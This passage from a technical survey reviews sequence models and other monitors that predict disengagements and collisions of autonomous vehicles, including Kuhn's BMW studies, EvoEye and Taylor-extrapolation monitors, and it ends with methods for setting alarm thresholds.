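Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) describe the first version in *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*. It used three months of BMW recordings and reached an accuracy of more than 80% up to seven seconds ahead. Its inputs included the number of objects the car had detected, so this report classes it as a grey-box monitor. Kuhn's thesis, which covers six months of test drives in all weather, drops this input and uses only speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn.

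Kuhn kept the ten seconds before each of the 2,549 disengagements and added the same number of ten-second sequences chosen at random from undisturbed driving, for a total of about 14 hours. Each sequence contains 100 readings of each of the five signals, taken ten times per second.

Some of the disengagements were automatic. The car hands back control when, for example, it gets too close to another vehicle, detects an object with too much uncertainty or receives poor sensor data. In the others, the safety driver stepped in because the car had not reacted to a problem. Kuhn considers the second kind more critical, since the car's checks had missed the problem. But the thesis doesn't give the number of each kind or separate results for them. A monitor could therefore score well mainly by predicting when the car's built-in checks will trigger, which would add little safety.

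To produce training examples, Kuhn cut each ten-second sequence into 71 overlapping three-second windows. Each window shares 29 of its 30 readings with the next. Kuhn labelled all windows from a sequence that ended in a disengagement "failure", and all others "success". The 5,098 sequences give about 362,000 windows, which are much less varied than the same number of windows from separate sequences would be. Kuhn used 80% of the sequences for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing.

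### The network and its filter

The classifier has two LSTM layers of 40 units, followed by three ordinary layers that turn the result into a failure probability. The LSTM layers are bidirectional, so half of each layer processes the window forwards and the other half backwards. Processing it backwards requires no future data, because the whole window has already happened. The network is tiny, with about 20,000 weights, and takes 3.8 milliseconds per prediction.

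A bump in the road can briefly change the steering angle and cause a false alarm. Kuhn therefore averages the last H predictions:

P̄(t) = (1/H) [P(t) + P(t−1) + … + P(t−H+1)],

where H is the number of readings in a window, or 30 for three-second windows. The monitor predicts a failure when this average exceeds 0.45.

The average delays the alarm. If the raw probability jumps from 0 to 1, the average takes 14 predictions, or about 1.4 seconds, to pass the threshold. In the example of the car that cut in about one second before the takeover, the alarm would have come too late unless the monitor's risk estimate for the junction was already high.

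### Accuracy seven seconds ahead

Kuhn trained the network once for each of five window lengths and tested it on 255 sequences of each class.

| Window | Accuracy before averaging | Accuracy after averaging | AUROC after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 68.9% | 69.5% | 0.757 |
| 2 s | 70.0% | 70.1% | 0.766 |
| 3 s | 75.9% | 78.2% | 0.846 |
| 4 s | 73.4% | 73.3% | 0.792 |
| 5 s | 73.9% | 74.2% | 0.801 |

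Three-second windows did best. The thesis text pairs their accuracy of 78.2% with an AUROC of 0.826, but that AUROC is the value before averaging. Their lead over the other lengths is hard to explain, since four-second windows contain the same information plus one more second and should do nearly as well. Part of the difference may be chance. With 510 test sequences, the margin of error for an accuracy of 78% is about 3.6 percentage points in either direction, and a second training run might have changed the order. Kuhn also picked the best length from these test results, which tends to overstate its accuracy.

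At a threshold of 0.45, the monitor identified 80% of the failing moments. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies a false positive rate of about 24%.

The widely quoted warning time of seven seconds comes from the test set-up, because the recordings are ten seconds long and the monitor needs three seconds of data before its first prediction. Kuhn did not test whether the monitor could warn earlier, or what it would output 20 seconds before a disengagement. The monitor recognised over 75% of the disengagement sequences seven seconds ahead, and its accuracy rose noticeably only in the last three seconds. This suggests that the early predictions depend more on the general situation, such as slow driving near a junction, than on a specific developing danger.

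### Slow driving as a shortcut

To find out which signals matter, Kuhn removed them one at a time and retrained the network.

| Removed signal | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rate of turn | 4.3 |
| Speed | 4.1 |
| Steering angle | 4.1 |
| Sideways acceleration | 3.7 |
| Forward acceleration | 2.7 |

The network can work out braking from the change in speed between readings, even without forward acceleration. The small loss from removing forward acceleration therefore doesn't show how much the monitor depends on braking. To test this, Kuhn would have had to remove both speed and forward acceleration, or leave out the last six seconds, when the cars in the disengagement sequences had begun to brake harder.

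If the driving system is braking because it has detected a problem, the monitor's warning partly repeats information the car already has. The warning can still be useful to a safety driver, but the monitor will be least helpful when the car fails to detect an obstacle and drives on at a steady speed.

The monitor's mistakes also show how strongly it relies on speed. In undisturbed sequences, the average speed was almost twice as high when the monitor was right as when it was wrong. In disengagement sequences, speeds were over 50% higher when it was wrong. The network had apparently learned to associate slow driving with failures, so it raised false alarms in slow but safe traffic and missed failures at higher speeds. It also often made mistakes in left turns, which are harder than right turns at German junctions because the car usually has to cross oncoming traffic.

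### Planned trajectories

A car's planner can repeatedly change its plan while the car is still driving straight ahead. Kuhn's second LSTM checks for such changes in the planned trajectories, which give the car's intended positions for the next three seconds. In one recording, the car planned to change to the left lane but stayed on the right. It then planned sharper and sharper turns to complete the manoeuvre, and finally planned to stop. At that point the safety driver took over.

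*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2021) introduced this method. For the thesis, Kuhn added another month of recordings because some of the earlier ones lacked planned trajectories, which brought the number of disengagements to 2,624. The network has two LSTM layers of 100 units and four further layers. It takes 30 consecutive trajectories of 30 points each. Kuhn rotated the trajectories so that the car's latest direction was always the same, because otherwise the network might have learned that northbound cars fail more often.

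For comparison, Kuhn also reduced each trajectory to its length and its total change of direction. The planned path turned by about 25 degrees in total in undisturbed driving and by more than 45 degrees in the last four seconds before a disengagement. (The thesis's formula gives the average angle per point, but 25 degrees at each of 28 points would mean almost two full circles in three seconds, so these figures must be totals.) The average length was 34.2 metres in undisturbed driving and 30.9 metres in the disengagement sequences, which corresponds to planned speeds of about 41 and 37 km/h.

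| Input and classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length and change of direction, support vector machine | – | 0.719 |
| Length and change of direction, LSTM | – | 0.779 |
| Car's motion, LSTM | 78.8% | 0.852 |
| Planned trajectories, LSTM | 79.6% | 0.872 |

The support vector machine used only these two numbers from a single moment and reached an AUROC of 0.719. Much of the difference between the two kinds of recording is therefore visible in how fast and how straight the car plans to drive. Replacing the support vector machine with an LSTM that received the same two numbers over three seconds raised the AUROC by 0.06, and giving the LSTM the full trajectories added another 0.09.

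The trajectory LSTM was more accurate than the motion LSTM when the disengagement was at least three seconds away, and slightly less accurate after that. This makes sense, because a new plan takes time to affect the car's motion. Overall, the difference in accuracy is only 0.8 percentage points, or about four test sequences. The trajectory LSTM also requires the planner's output, which an outside observer would not normally have.

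### Adding the camera

Kuhn's most accurate single monitor contains no LSTM. It uses pictures of the changes between camera frames, like those from the Munich intersection described earlier. ResNet-50, a network pretrained to classify ordinary photographs, sorts these pictures into failures and successes. It reached 85.1% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.915. In tests on the earlier set of recordings, it recognised over 82% of the disengagement sequences seven seconds ahead.

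Heat maps show which parts of the image influenced the prediction. In one of Kuhn's examples, ResNet-50 predicted a failure from a traffic light and the car ahead, both of which can be visible long before a failure. In another, it focused on a car cutting in from the right. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) similarly write that images reveal generally difficult situations, such as crowded junctions, several seconds ahead, while the car's motion reveals sudden braking or swerving just before the failure.

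The final monitor averages the failure probabilities from the separate classifiers. Giving more weight to the more accurate classifiers did not improve the results.

| Inputs | Accuracy | AUROC | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 85.1% | 0.915 | 59.5 ms |
| Motion and trajectories | 81.1% | 0.883 | 9.7 ms |
| Images and motion | 88.2% | 0.953 | 63.3 ms |
| Images and trajectories | 88.8% | 0.956 | 65.4 ms |
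| All three | 89.1% | 0.956 | 69.2 ms |

Adding either LSTM to the image classifier improved accuracy by more than three percentage points, because the classifiers tended to make different mistakes. Adding the other LSTM as well made almost no further difference. A developer without access to the planned trajectories would therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

The combination of all three recognised over 86% of the disengagement sequences seven seconds ahead, with a false positive rate below 15%. The 2020 version, which used only images and motion, had an accuracy of over 85% with a false positive rate of 20%. TUM's press release gives the 85% but not the false positive rate. That rate matters because nearly all ordinary driving is safe, compared with only half of the test sequences, so most alarms on the road would be false.

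### Comparison with *Arguing Machines*

Kuhn tested the method of Fridman and colleagues on the BMW recordings. The second steering network, retrained on undisturbed BMW driving, was nearly as accurate as the original (average error 1.2 versus 1.1). But its disagreement with the car predicted disengagements with an accuracy of only 56.6% and an AUROC of 0.578, close to chance. A score based on how much several steering networks disagree, adapted from Michelmore and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 0.635. On the same recordings, the motion LSTM reached 0.846 and the image classifier 0.917.

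The fall from 90.4% to 56.6% has several possible causes. Kuhn's test includes predictions up to seven seconds ahead and excludes the second after the takeover, when disagreement about steering is likely to be greatest. The driving also differed. According to Kuhn, the Tesla recordings came from highways, where staying in the lane is the main task, while the driving around Munich also involved junctions and crossing traffic. If a car should brake for a pedestrian but keeps going, two steering networks may both correctly output "straight", so their disagreement is zero.

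The comparison shows that steering disagreement is a poor general predictor of failures in city driving. It is less informative about how much better LSTMs are, because Kuhn's classifiers learned from about 2,000 disengagements from the same test fleet, while the other two methods learned from none. Kuhn acknowledges this and notes that the older methods are easier to apply to a new system.

### When does a failure begin?

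The classifiers are trained to treat all ten seconds before a disengagement as failure, although the cause may appear well into that period. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road two seconds before the safety driver takes over. Of the 71 three-second windows in the recording, about 50 end before the pedestrian appears. These are still labelled "failure", so the network learns to associate failure with whatever else they contain, such as a slow approach to a junction. This association is useful if pedestrians often step out at that junction, but misleading if the location was a coincidence.

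*DRARL* provides some evidence that the starting point matters. When it retrained a driving policy on recorded disengagements, starting from the moment of takeover brought almost no improvement because the cause lay further back. Starting earlier did not always help more, and the best results came from finding a separate starting point for each recording. *DRARL* used this method to improve driving rather than to predict failures, but a developer could use the same starting points to label only the windows that come after the cause.

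The choice of safe sequences is just as important. Kuhn drew them at random from all undisturbed driving, while disengagements presumably happen more often at difficult places. A classifier can score well by distinguishing a busy junction from an open road, even if it cannot predict whether the car will fail at the junction on a given pass. A stricter test would compare each disengagement with safe drives through the same place at a similar speed. Kuhn also doesn't report separating places or software versions between training and test data. If the test cars regularly failed at one particular junction, recordings of it could have been in both sets.

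The labels also depend on the safety drivers, because training treats a precautionary takeover the same as one that narrowly avoided a crash. If drivers routinely take over at construction sites as a precaution, the monitor will learn to predict failure at such sites, whether or not the car could have handled them.

### Tests on public recordings

All of these results come only from BMW prototypes, and BMW has not published the recordings. By late 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the study on another company's self-driving cars. The closest public test uses ordinary cars with driver assistance. In *BATON*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 1,793 takeovers among 150 drivers and tested whether models, including sequence models, could predict them up to five seconds ahead. Researchers can split the benchmark so that the training and test data share no drivers or vehicles.

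Wang and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. In the first, the models could use the driver's inputs, such as pressure on the pedals, to detect that a takeover was starting. In the second, they withheld all signals of the driver overriding the system and ended each recording before the override began. The models that did best on the first task scored close to the base rate on the second, hardly better than guessing. They conclude that the remaining signals, which include road video, contain little advance information about takeovers.

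The BATON result doesn't refute Kuhn's results. The BATON takeovers include every kind of disengagement, and a car's owner may switch off the assistance for reasons a road camera can't show. BMW's safety drivers were there to step in when the system was in trouble, and those disengagements should be easier to predict. The driver's own actions also can't explain an accuracy of over 75% seven seconds before the takeover. But the BATON result makes it more important to find out how much of Kuhn's early accuracy would remain in a comparison with safe drives through the same places.

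Wang and Zhou made a fairer comparison for one common situation, a car with driver assistance approaching the vehicle ahead. They compared approaches that ended in a takeover with approaches from the same drives that began at similar speeds but did not end in a takeover. They measured looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining gap, or the inverse of time-to-collision. At a closing speed of 8 m/s and a gap of 24 metres, looming is 0.33 per second.

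They first fitted a simple formula to 822 recordings of how people braked after taking over. For each approach, they used it to calculate how looming would have developed over one second if a person had been driving. A takeover was more likely to follow when the actual value was higher than the calculated one. Their main analysis used only approaches in which the driver had not touched the controls before the car began to close in. In this situation, the car's motion relative to the vehicle ahead therefore contains some advance information about takeovers. Kuhn's motion LSTM cannot use this information because none of its five signals measures the distance to other vehicles.

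## Sequence models that predict collisions

A collision label depends only on whether the car hits something, so unlike a disengagement label, it excludes the precautionary takeovers that add noise to Kuhn's training data. But collision examples are scarce. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) point out in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* that no failure logs from autonomous vehicles are publicly available. Researchers therefore use human drivers' crashes or simulate them.

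Sequence models can predict a collision in two ways. A classifier takes a window of recent data and directly outputs the probability of a collision within the prediction horizon. A forecaster predicts how the car and its surroundings will move, then checks whether the predicted positions overlap.

A forecaster can learn from ordinary driving, because each recording shows what happened next, whereas a classifier needs recorded crashes. The forecaster's developer can also redefine failure, for example from contact to coming within one metre, without retraining it. But a forecaster needs the obstacles' positions, and its errors grow the further ahead it predicts.

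### Crashes recorded by dashcams

Recorded crashes of human drivers are no longer scarce. In *Beyond the Beep*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on 178,500 labelled dashcam videos, 24,100 of them positive examples. They found many of the positive examples by running an earlier classifier, from *BADAS* (2025), on millions of unlabelled drives and having human annotators check the clips it scored as risky.

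The new classifier takes 16 frames that cover two seconds. A large video network turns them into a compact description of the scene and estimates what that description will be one second later. A small network then converts both descriptions into a collision probability. On a public set of 1,344 clips, average precision rose from 0.925 to 0.940 and the false positive rate fell from 10.9% to 4.6%.

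The largest version warned before 91.3% of events, on average 1.31 seconds ahead. The smallest version warned before only 85.5% of events, but its average warning time was longer, at 1.46 seconds. The averages cover only detected events, and the smallest version's is longer because it misses many events that develop late.

Such classifiers may not transfer well to other recordings. Gupta and colleagues tested one on 200 videos from the dataset it was trained on and 200 from another crash dataset. Its F1 score, defined as 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R, was 65% on the first set and 25% on the second. They also tested a general vision-language model without training it on labelled crashes. Its F1 scores on the two sets were 54% and 70%, rising to 71% and 78% when it was given a list of typical crash causes.

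Dashcam footage of crashes shows which traffic situations are dangerous for human drivers, but it can't show where a particular automated driving system fails, for example because its perception system doesn't detect an obstacle.

### An early predictor with a measure of doubt

Strickland, Fainekos and Ben Amor (2017), in *Deep Predictive Models for Collision Risk Assessment in Autonomous Driving*, trained a classifier on simulated accidents. The classifier takes camera images, the vehicle's state and its steering actions as input. It is a convolutional LSTM, which replaces an LSTM's matrix multiplications with small image filters so its memory keeps the layout of the scene.

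The network is also Bayesian, meaning that it estimates how uncertain its prediction is. It does this with dropout, which switches off a random selection of its units. Running the network N times on the same input gives N slightly different probabilities p₁, …, p_N. Their mean is the predicted risk, and their variance measures the uncertainty:

p̄ = (1/N) Σ p_k, variance = (1/N) Σ (p_k − p̄)².

In an invented example, three runs of the monitor give 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 for one scene and 0.45, 0.85 and 0.95 for another. The mean is 0.75 for both, but the second prediction is much less certain. The randomness is in the monitor rather than the driving system, so the method is still black-box.

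In a simple simulator, the network predicted accidents with reasonable accuracy, especially with several cameras. The work showed early on that a sequence model could learn from simulated crashes, but results from such a simple simulator provide little evidence about real traffic.

### Searching for crashes in simulation

Random simulation wastes time if the driving system rarely crashes. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a learning algorithm to disturb the car's surroundings until the car crashes. The algorithm receives a higher reward for more probable disturbances, so it searches for the most likely way to cause a crash.

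Moss used this method to generate training data. A simulated car approaches a stopped vehicle on a three-lane highway while the search adds errors to the measured positions. Each simulation stops at a collision or after 30 seconds. The failure model receives the final distance d between the vehicles and the final rate r at which d decreases.

The most flexible version fits one Gaussian to the final moments of safe simulations and another to those of crashes. For x = (r, d), its score is

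δ(x) = 2 [NLL_safe(x) − NLL_crash(x)].

This is twice the log-likelihood ratio described earlier. Moss added the score to the search algorithm's reward, to guide it towards more crashes.

With large position errors, the share of simulations that ended in a crash rose from 14% to 64%. With smaller errors, it rose from 0.4% to 13%, although the model was trained on 1,000 simulations with only three crashes. The result for smaller errors varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points.

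The model classified completed simulations with 97 to 98% precision and at least 99.7% recall. Two cars that have just collided are necessarily close together, so these figures are almost no evidence of how well the model would warn a driver three seconds before a crash. Moss designed it to find failures in testing and did not present it as an on-road monitor. The crashes it finds also can't be used to estimate how often a car would crash on the road, because the search is designed to make crashes common.

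### Extrapolating the car's motion

The simplest forecast extrapolates the car's current motion. Time-to-collision does this assuming constant speed. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) also includes acceleration and, optionally, higher derivatives. The method needs no training data and no knowledge of how the car or its controller works.

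Let x₀ be the latest position, x₋₁ the one before it, and τ the time between readings. The monitor estimates the i-th derivative from past readings by

∇ⁱx₀ = (1/τⁱ) Σ (−1)ʲ C(i, j) x₋ⱼ, summed from j = 0 to i.

For i = 1 this is the speed, (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ, and for i = 2 the acceleration, (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ². A Taylor polynomial of degree l then predicts the position s seconds ahead:

x(s) ≈ x₀ + s∇x₀ + (s²/2)∇²x₀ + … + (sˡ/l!)∇ˡx₀.

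The monitor repeats this for every coordinate and raises an alarm if any predicted state within the horizon is unsafe.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that, for smooth motion, the error is at most

B s^(l+1)/(l + 1)! + Cτ + O(τ²).

B is the largest value of the next higher derivative during the forecast, and C depends on the derivatives up to that order. The first term comes from truncating the polynomial, and the others come from estimating derivatives with readings taken τ apart. The bound as written is safe only for forecasts up to about one second, because C leaves out factors that grow with s.

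The first term shows why a higher degree doesn't always help. Suppose a car's acceleration can reach 5 m/s² and can change by up to 10 m/s² per second. The table gives the first term for constant speed (l = 1) and constant acceleration (l = 2).

| Forecast | Constant speed | Constant acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.6 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 s | 2.5 m | 1.7 m |
| 3 s | 22.5 m | 45 m |

Constant acceleration has the tighter bound up to 1.5 seconds, but after that it is worse. At a three-second horizon, neither guarantee is useful in traffic.

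Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on small simulated racing cars, taking a hundred readings per second. Coming within half a metre of the track boundary counted as a failure. Some controllers followed a planned path smoothly, while others steered towards the largest gap, which made the motion jerkier.

| Controller and horizon | Failures predicted, Taylor | Failures predicted, constant speed | False positive rate, Taylor | False positive rate, constant speed |
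|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path, 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Planned path, 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Largest gap, 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Largest gap, 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

Taylor extrapolation was clearly better than constant-speed forecasting for smooth driving. With controllers that drove jerkily, it still predicted more failures but raised more false alarms, and constant-speed forecasts became slightly more accurate beyond about 0.8 seconds.

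The method assumes exact measurements, which a road car would not have. If each position has an independent error of one millimetre, the acceleration calculated from three readings 0.01 seconds apart has an error of about 24 m/s². A developer would have to smooth the readings or space them further apart, and either change would make the monitor slower to detect sudden braking.

### Forecasting a safety metric

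A learned forecaster can pick up patterns that a polynomial misses, such as a car that drifts out and then corrects itself. It can also predict only a single number that measures how close the system is to a failure, as Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) do in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*.

For lane keeping, this number is

y = |distance from the centre of the track| − 5 metres.

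The value y is negative while the car is within the limit, and a failure occurs when y reaches zero. The forecaster uses recent values of y, the driving network's recent steering outputs and a description of the conditions, such as the weather. The monitor raises an alarm if any forecast value of y within the horizon is zero or higher.

The networks forecast quantiles because a single best guess would miss many failures. The true value should stay below the forecast for quantile q with probability q. A common training method penalises errors unequally. If the actual value is e above the forecast, the penalty is qe, and if it is e below, the penalty is (1 − q)e. With q = 0.995, a forecast one metre too low is penalised 199 times as much as one a metre too high, so the network learns to give a pessimistic value.

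Sharifi and colleagues tested four networks on recordings of DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator, with three seconds of history and a three-second horizon. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) uses attention to weight past moments differently. DeepAR used an LSTM in this test. MQCNN and Seq2Seq process the history with convolutions.

| Network | Precision, q = 0.5 | Recall, q = 0.5 | Precision, q = 0.995 | Recall, q = 0.995 |
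|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 88.0% | 62.7% | 60.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepAR | 96.8% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 91.1% |
| MQCNN | 86.7% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 98.5% |
| Seq2Seq | 81.0% | 61.9% | 50.5% | 95.5% |

The choice of quantile affected recall much more than the choice of network did. At the pessimistic setting, TFT caught nearly all failures, but about 40% of its alarms were false.

TFT's lead over DeepAR, the LSTM model, is weak evidence for transformers because DeepAR can't take the steering outputs as input. The data set was also small, with 175 stretches of driving that averaged 17.5 seconds. The networks trained on the earlier part of each stretch and predicted the end, so the test doesn't show how they would do on a new road. An outside monitor would need an accurate map and position to calculate y.

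A larger test used 1,996 simulations of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. For departures of more than 5 metres from the centreline, TFT's recall rounded to 100% and its precision was 92%. But the aircraft often stayed more than 5 metres to the side for a long time, so many of the correct predictions were probably about a failure that had already begun. For deviations in heading, recall was 93% but precision was only 31%.

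DeepAR had the best overall score on the aircraft data with a 12-second horizon. However, it forecasts one step at a time, so its computing time grows with the horizon. With a long history, it took more than 10 milliseconds, compared with about 2 milliseconds for the other networks.

### Collision prediction from module messages

Cheng and colleagues use direct classification in EvoEye, the grey-box monitor for Apollo introduced earlier. They connected Apollo to the CARLA simulator and had it process the simulated sensor data itself, so the recordings include Apollo's perception errors. In some scenarios, six vehicles cut in, overtake or brake on a highway. In the others, Apollo crosses an intersection without traffic lights while five vehicles turn or cross.

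They varied speeds, positions and timing at random for 12 hours in each kind of scenario. They used the first six hours for training and divided the rest between choosing the threshold and testing. The training data contained 107 highway drives with 36 collisions and 177 intersection drives with 137 collisions.

EvoEye processes five frames, taken 0.05 seconds apart, in four steps:

1. Separate small networks encode the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, Apollo's planned trajectory and its control commands. For obstacles and predicted paths, a weighted average handles the changing number of vehicles.
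2. Another small network combines the four codes into one description of the frame.
3. The monitor places the five descriptions side by side in order of time, and a further network combines them.
4. A final layer outputs a number between 0 and 1, the risk of a collision within three seconds.

The monitor uses ordinary layers instead of an LSTM. Because its window always has five frames, these layers can learn what a change between the first and last frames means. The whole monitor has about 25,000 weights and runs in 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

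Cheng and colleagues compared the collision predictor with time-to-collision and with an autoencoder that takes the same messages but was trained only on collision-free frames. They used separate data to set each threshold for a 5% false positive rate.

| Monitor | Highway: AUROC | Highway: recall | Highway: precision | Intersection: AUROC | Intersection: recall | Intersection: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
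| EvoEye, initial training | 0.774 | 49% | 22% | 0.918 | 65% | 71% |
| Time-to-collision | 0.558 | 0% | – | 0.857 | 35% | 51% |
| Autoencoder | 0.579 | 11% | 6% | 0.714 | 23% | 33% |

EvoEye and the autoencoder receive the same messages, so EvoEye's lead suggests that even 36 recorded collisions can be more useful than a detailed model of normal driving. However, the test collisions came from the same two kinds of scenario, which favours a monitor trained on similar crashes.

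The results are less impressive for whole drives. EvoEye raised an alarm before all 25 highway collisions, with a median lead time of 4.2 seconds, and before 98 of the 99 intersection collisions, with a median of 2.8 seconds. But its precision per drive implies that, among drives that ended safely, it also raised alarms in 42 of 50 on the highway and 26 of 33 at intersections. Requiring three alarm frames in a row reduced these false alarms to 39 and 18 drives, but EvoEye then caught only 91 of the intersection collisions.

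F1 doesn't show this problem because most of the intersection drives ended in a collision. A monitor that raised an alarm in every drive would have an F1 of 85.7%, the same as time-to-collision and only slightly below EvoEye's 87.9%.

### Learning from the monitor's mistakes

More random simulations mostly repeat situations that the monitor already handles. EvoEye therefore looks for new drives near those it gets wrong. After each simulated drive x with n frames, it calculates the average error

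f(x) = (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|,

where ŷᵢ is the predicted risk in frame i and yᵢ is that frame's label, 1 or 0. A false alarm raises f just as a missed collision does.

To create a new drive, the program picks an earlier one at random. It then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the monitor's errors on all drives with similar settings and adds the two. A high mean indicates that the monitor handles these settings badly, and a high standard deviation indicates that small changes in them can greatly change its error. The program divides the sum by the largest sum found for any drive to get the probability that it will try new settings near those of the earlier drive. Otherwise, it picks settings at random from the whole range.

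For example, if two neighbouring drives have errors of 0.1 and 0.5, their mean is 0.3 and their standard deviation is 0.2, which add up to 0.5. If the largest sum so far is 0.8, the program searches nearby with a probability of 0.5/0.8, or about 63%. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates all the errors.

Cheng and colleagues ran this method and two alternatives for six more hours of simulation. One alternative chose new drives at random, and the other, AVFuzzer, searched for dangerous ones.

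| Training data | Highway: F1 | Highway: AUROC | Intersection: F1 | Intersection: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial six hours | 30.1% | 0.774 | 67.8% | 0.918 |
| Plus random drives | 30.0% | 0.735 | 69.3% | 0.936 |
| Plus AVFuzzer drives | 28.4% | 0.723 | 68.1% | 0.925 |
| Plus EvoEye's drives | 34.4% | 0.800 | 71.5% | 0.943 |

On the highway, twice as much random data brought no improvement, while the targeted drives raised recall from 49% to 56%. At the intersection, random drives alone produced much of the gain. AVFuzzer may have done poorly because a search for collisions can keep finding ones that the monitor already predicts.

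With the targeted drives, EvoEye also caught 31% of the unsafe frames that the initial version had missed on the highway and 48% of those it had missed at the intersection. With random drives, it caught 14% and 39%.

Both parts of the search improved F1. Removing the error measure lowered F1 by 3.8 points on the highway and 3.3 at the intersection. Removing the rule for when to search nearby lowered it by 5.8 points on the highway but only 0.7 at the intersection. More data of this kind hardly helped the autoencoder, whose F1 fell from 7.5% to 6.6% on the highway and rose from 27.2% to 28.7% at the intersection.

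### How much history and which messages matter

Cheng and colleagues retrained the initial monitor with different numbers of frames.

| Frames | Highway F1 | Intersection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 63.8% |
| 3 | 29.0% | 65.5% |
| 5 | 30.1% | 67.8% |
| 7 | 28.5% | 65.2% |

Most of the highway gain came from using three frames instead of one. Three frames span only 0.1 seconds, but that is enough to show whether a vehicle is changing speed or direction. The decline at seven frames may be due to chance, because the highway test contains only 25 collisions. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from several seconds of history, since seven frames span only 0.3 seconds.

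They then added the modules' messages one at a time.

| Messages | Highway F1 | Intersection F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detected obstacles | 28.3% | 62.0% |
| Plus predicted paths | 28.9% | 60.8% |
| Plus planned trajectory | 26.7% | 65.8% |
| Plus control commands | 30.1% | 67.8% |

A monitor given only obstacle data came within 1.8 points of the full monitor on the highway and 5.8 points at the intersection. Adding Apollo's predictions for other vehicles made almost no difference. These results are encouraging for black-box monitoring because an outside monitor could detect obstacles with its own sensors, although its list would differ from Apollo's. The planned trajectory helped at the intersection, where a collision depends more on whether Apollo plans to wait or go.

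### LSTMs, transformers and simpler networks

EvoEye's results show that a collision predictor can work without an LSTM, but Cheng and colleagues did not test an LSTM on the same data. *HERMES* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It uses eight-frame sequences to predict traffic conflicts, or near-collisions, at intersections with traffic lights. Its thresholds allow a 5% false alarm rate.

| Model | Conflicts detected | Area under the precision-recall curve |
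|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.0% | 0.838 |
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU) | 76.9% | 0.812 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 76.3% | 0.802 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 76.2% | 0.799 |
| Random forest | 62.0% | – |

A GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM, and a random forest combines many decision trees. The random forest received only summary figures for each sequence, while the other models received all eight frames. It did much worse than the others, which suggests that the order of events matters more than the choice of network. The transformer did best on average, but its results varied more between training runs than the LSTM's.

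The ranking can reverse when the task is to forecast positions. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026), an LSTM with one second of history predicted the next two seconds of traffic more accurately than a transformer. For one of the test vehicles, the LSTM's final predicted positions were about 90 centimetres closer to the true ones. Hidden road users also increased the transformer's errors more than the LSTM's.

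Larger LSTMs and longer windows don't reliably help either. *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers* (2025) compared three LSTM designs, and one with two LSTM layers did better on average than one with three. A longer window brought little or no improvement for two of the designs.

Timing errors between input signals can affect performance more than the choice of network. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder in Classification* (2026) tested whether networks could tell from a car's motion signals which assistance system, if any, was driving it. On clean data, the average F1 across classes was 93% for the transformer, 92% for the GRU and 90% for the LSTM. Small timing errors between the signals made all three perform much worse. A collision predictor that combines speed, steering and obstacle positions could have the same weakness, so its developer should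 test it with delayed and misaligned readings.

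## From scores to alarms: thresholds, false alarms and warning time

A monitor may produce 20 scores per second, but a driver or a fallback system needs a single decision. The developer therefore has to choose a threshold and decide how long the score must stay above it before the alarm sounds.

### Choosing a threshold

The simplest method needs only data from nominal driving. The developer sorts the nominal scores and sets the threshold so that a chosen share of them lies above it. With 1,000 scores and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-lowest score. SelfOracle's Gamma fit is a smoothed version of this method. The method limits false alarms but doesn't show how many failures the monitor will catch.

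If the developer also has recorded failures, a common choice is the threshold that maximises Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The table shows an invented monitor at three thresholds. The last column gives the total errors per 1,000 moments, counting each miss as 20 false alarms and assuming that 10 of the moments precede a failure.

| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | J | Cost |
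|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 0.58 | 100 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 0.70 | 139 |
| Low | 90% | 25% | 0.65 | 268 |

J is highest at the medium threshold, but the high threshold gives the lowest total loss from misses and false alarms. J does not account for how rare failures are. When 1% of moments precede a failure, maximising J minimises the total loss only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a fatal crash but not for a harmless disengagement.

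A car that keeps stopping for false alarms is of little use, even if nobody is hurt. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) therefore judge a monitor both by the hazardous situations it prevents and by the extent to which the car can still carry out its trip, which they call availability.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration adds a guarantee to the first method. The developer takes n nominal drives, reduces each one to a single number, such as its highest score, and sorts these numbers as s(1) ≤ … ≤ s(n). For a permitted false alarm rate α, the threshold is

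θ = s(k), where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The probability that a new nominal drive exceeds θ is then at most α.

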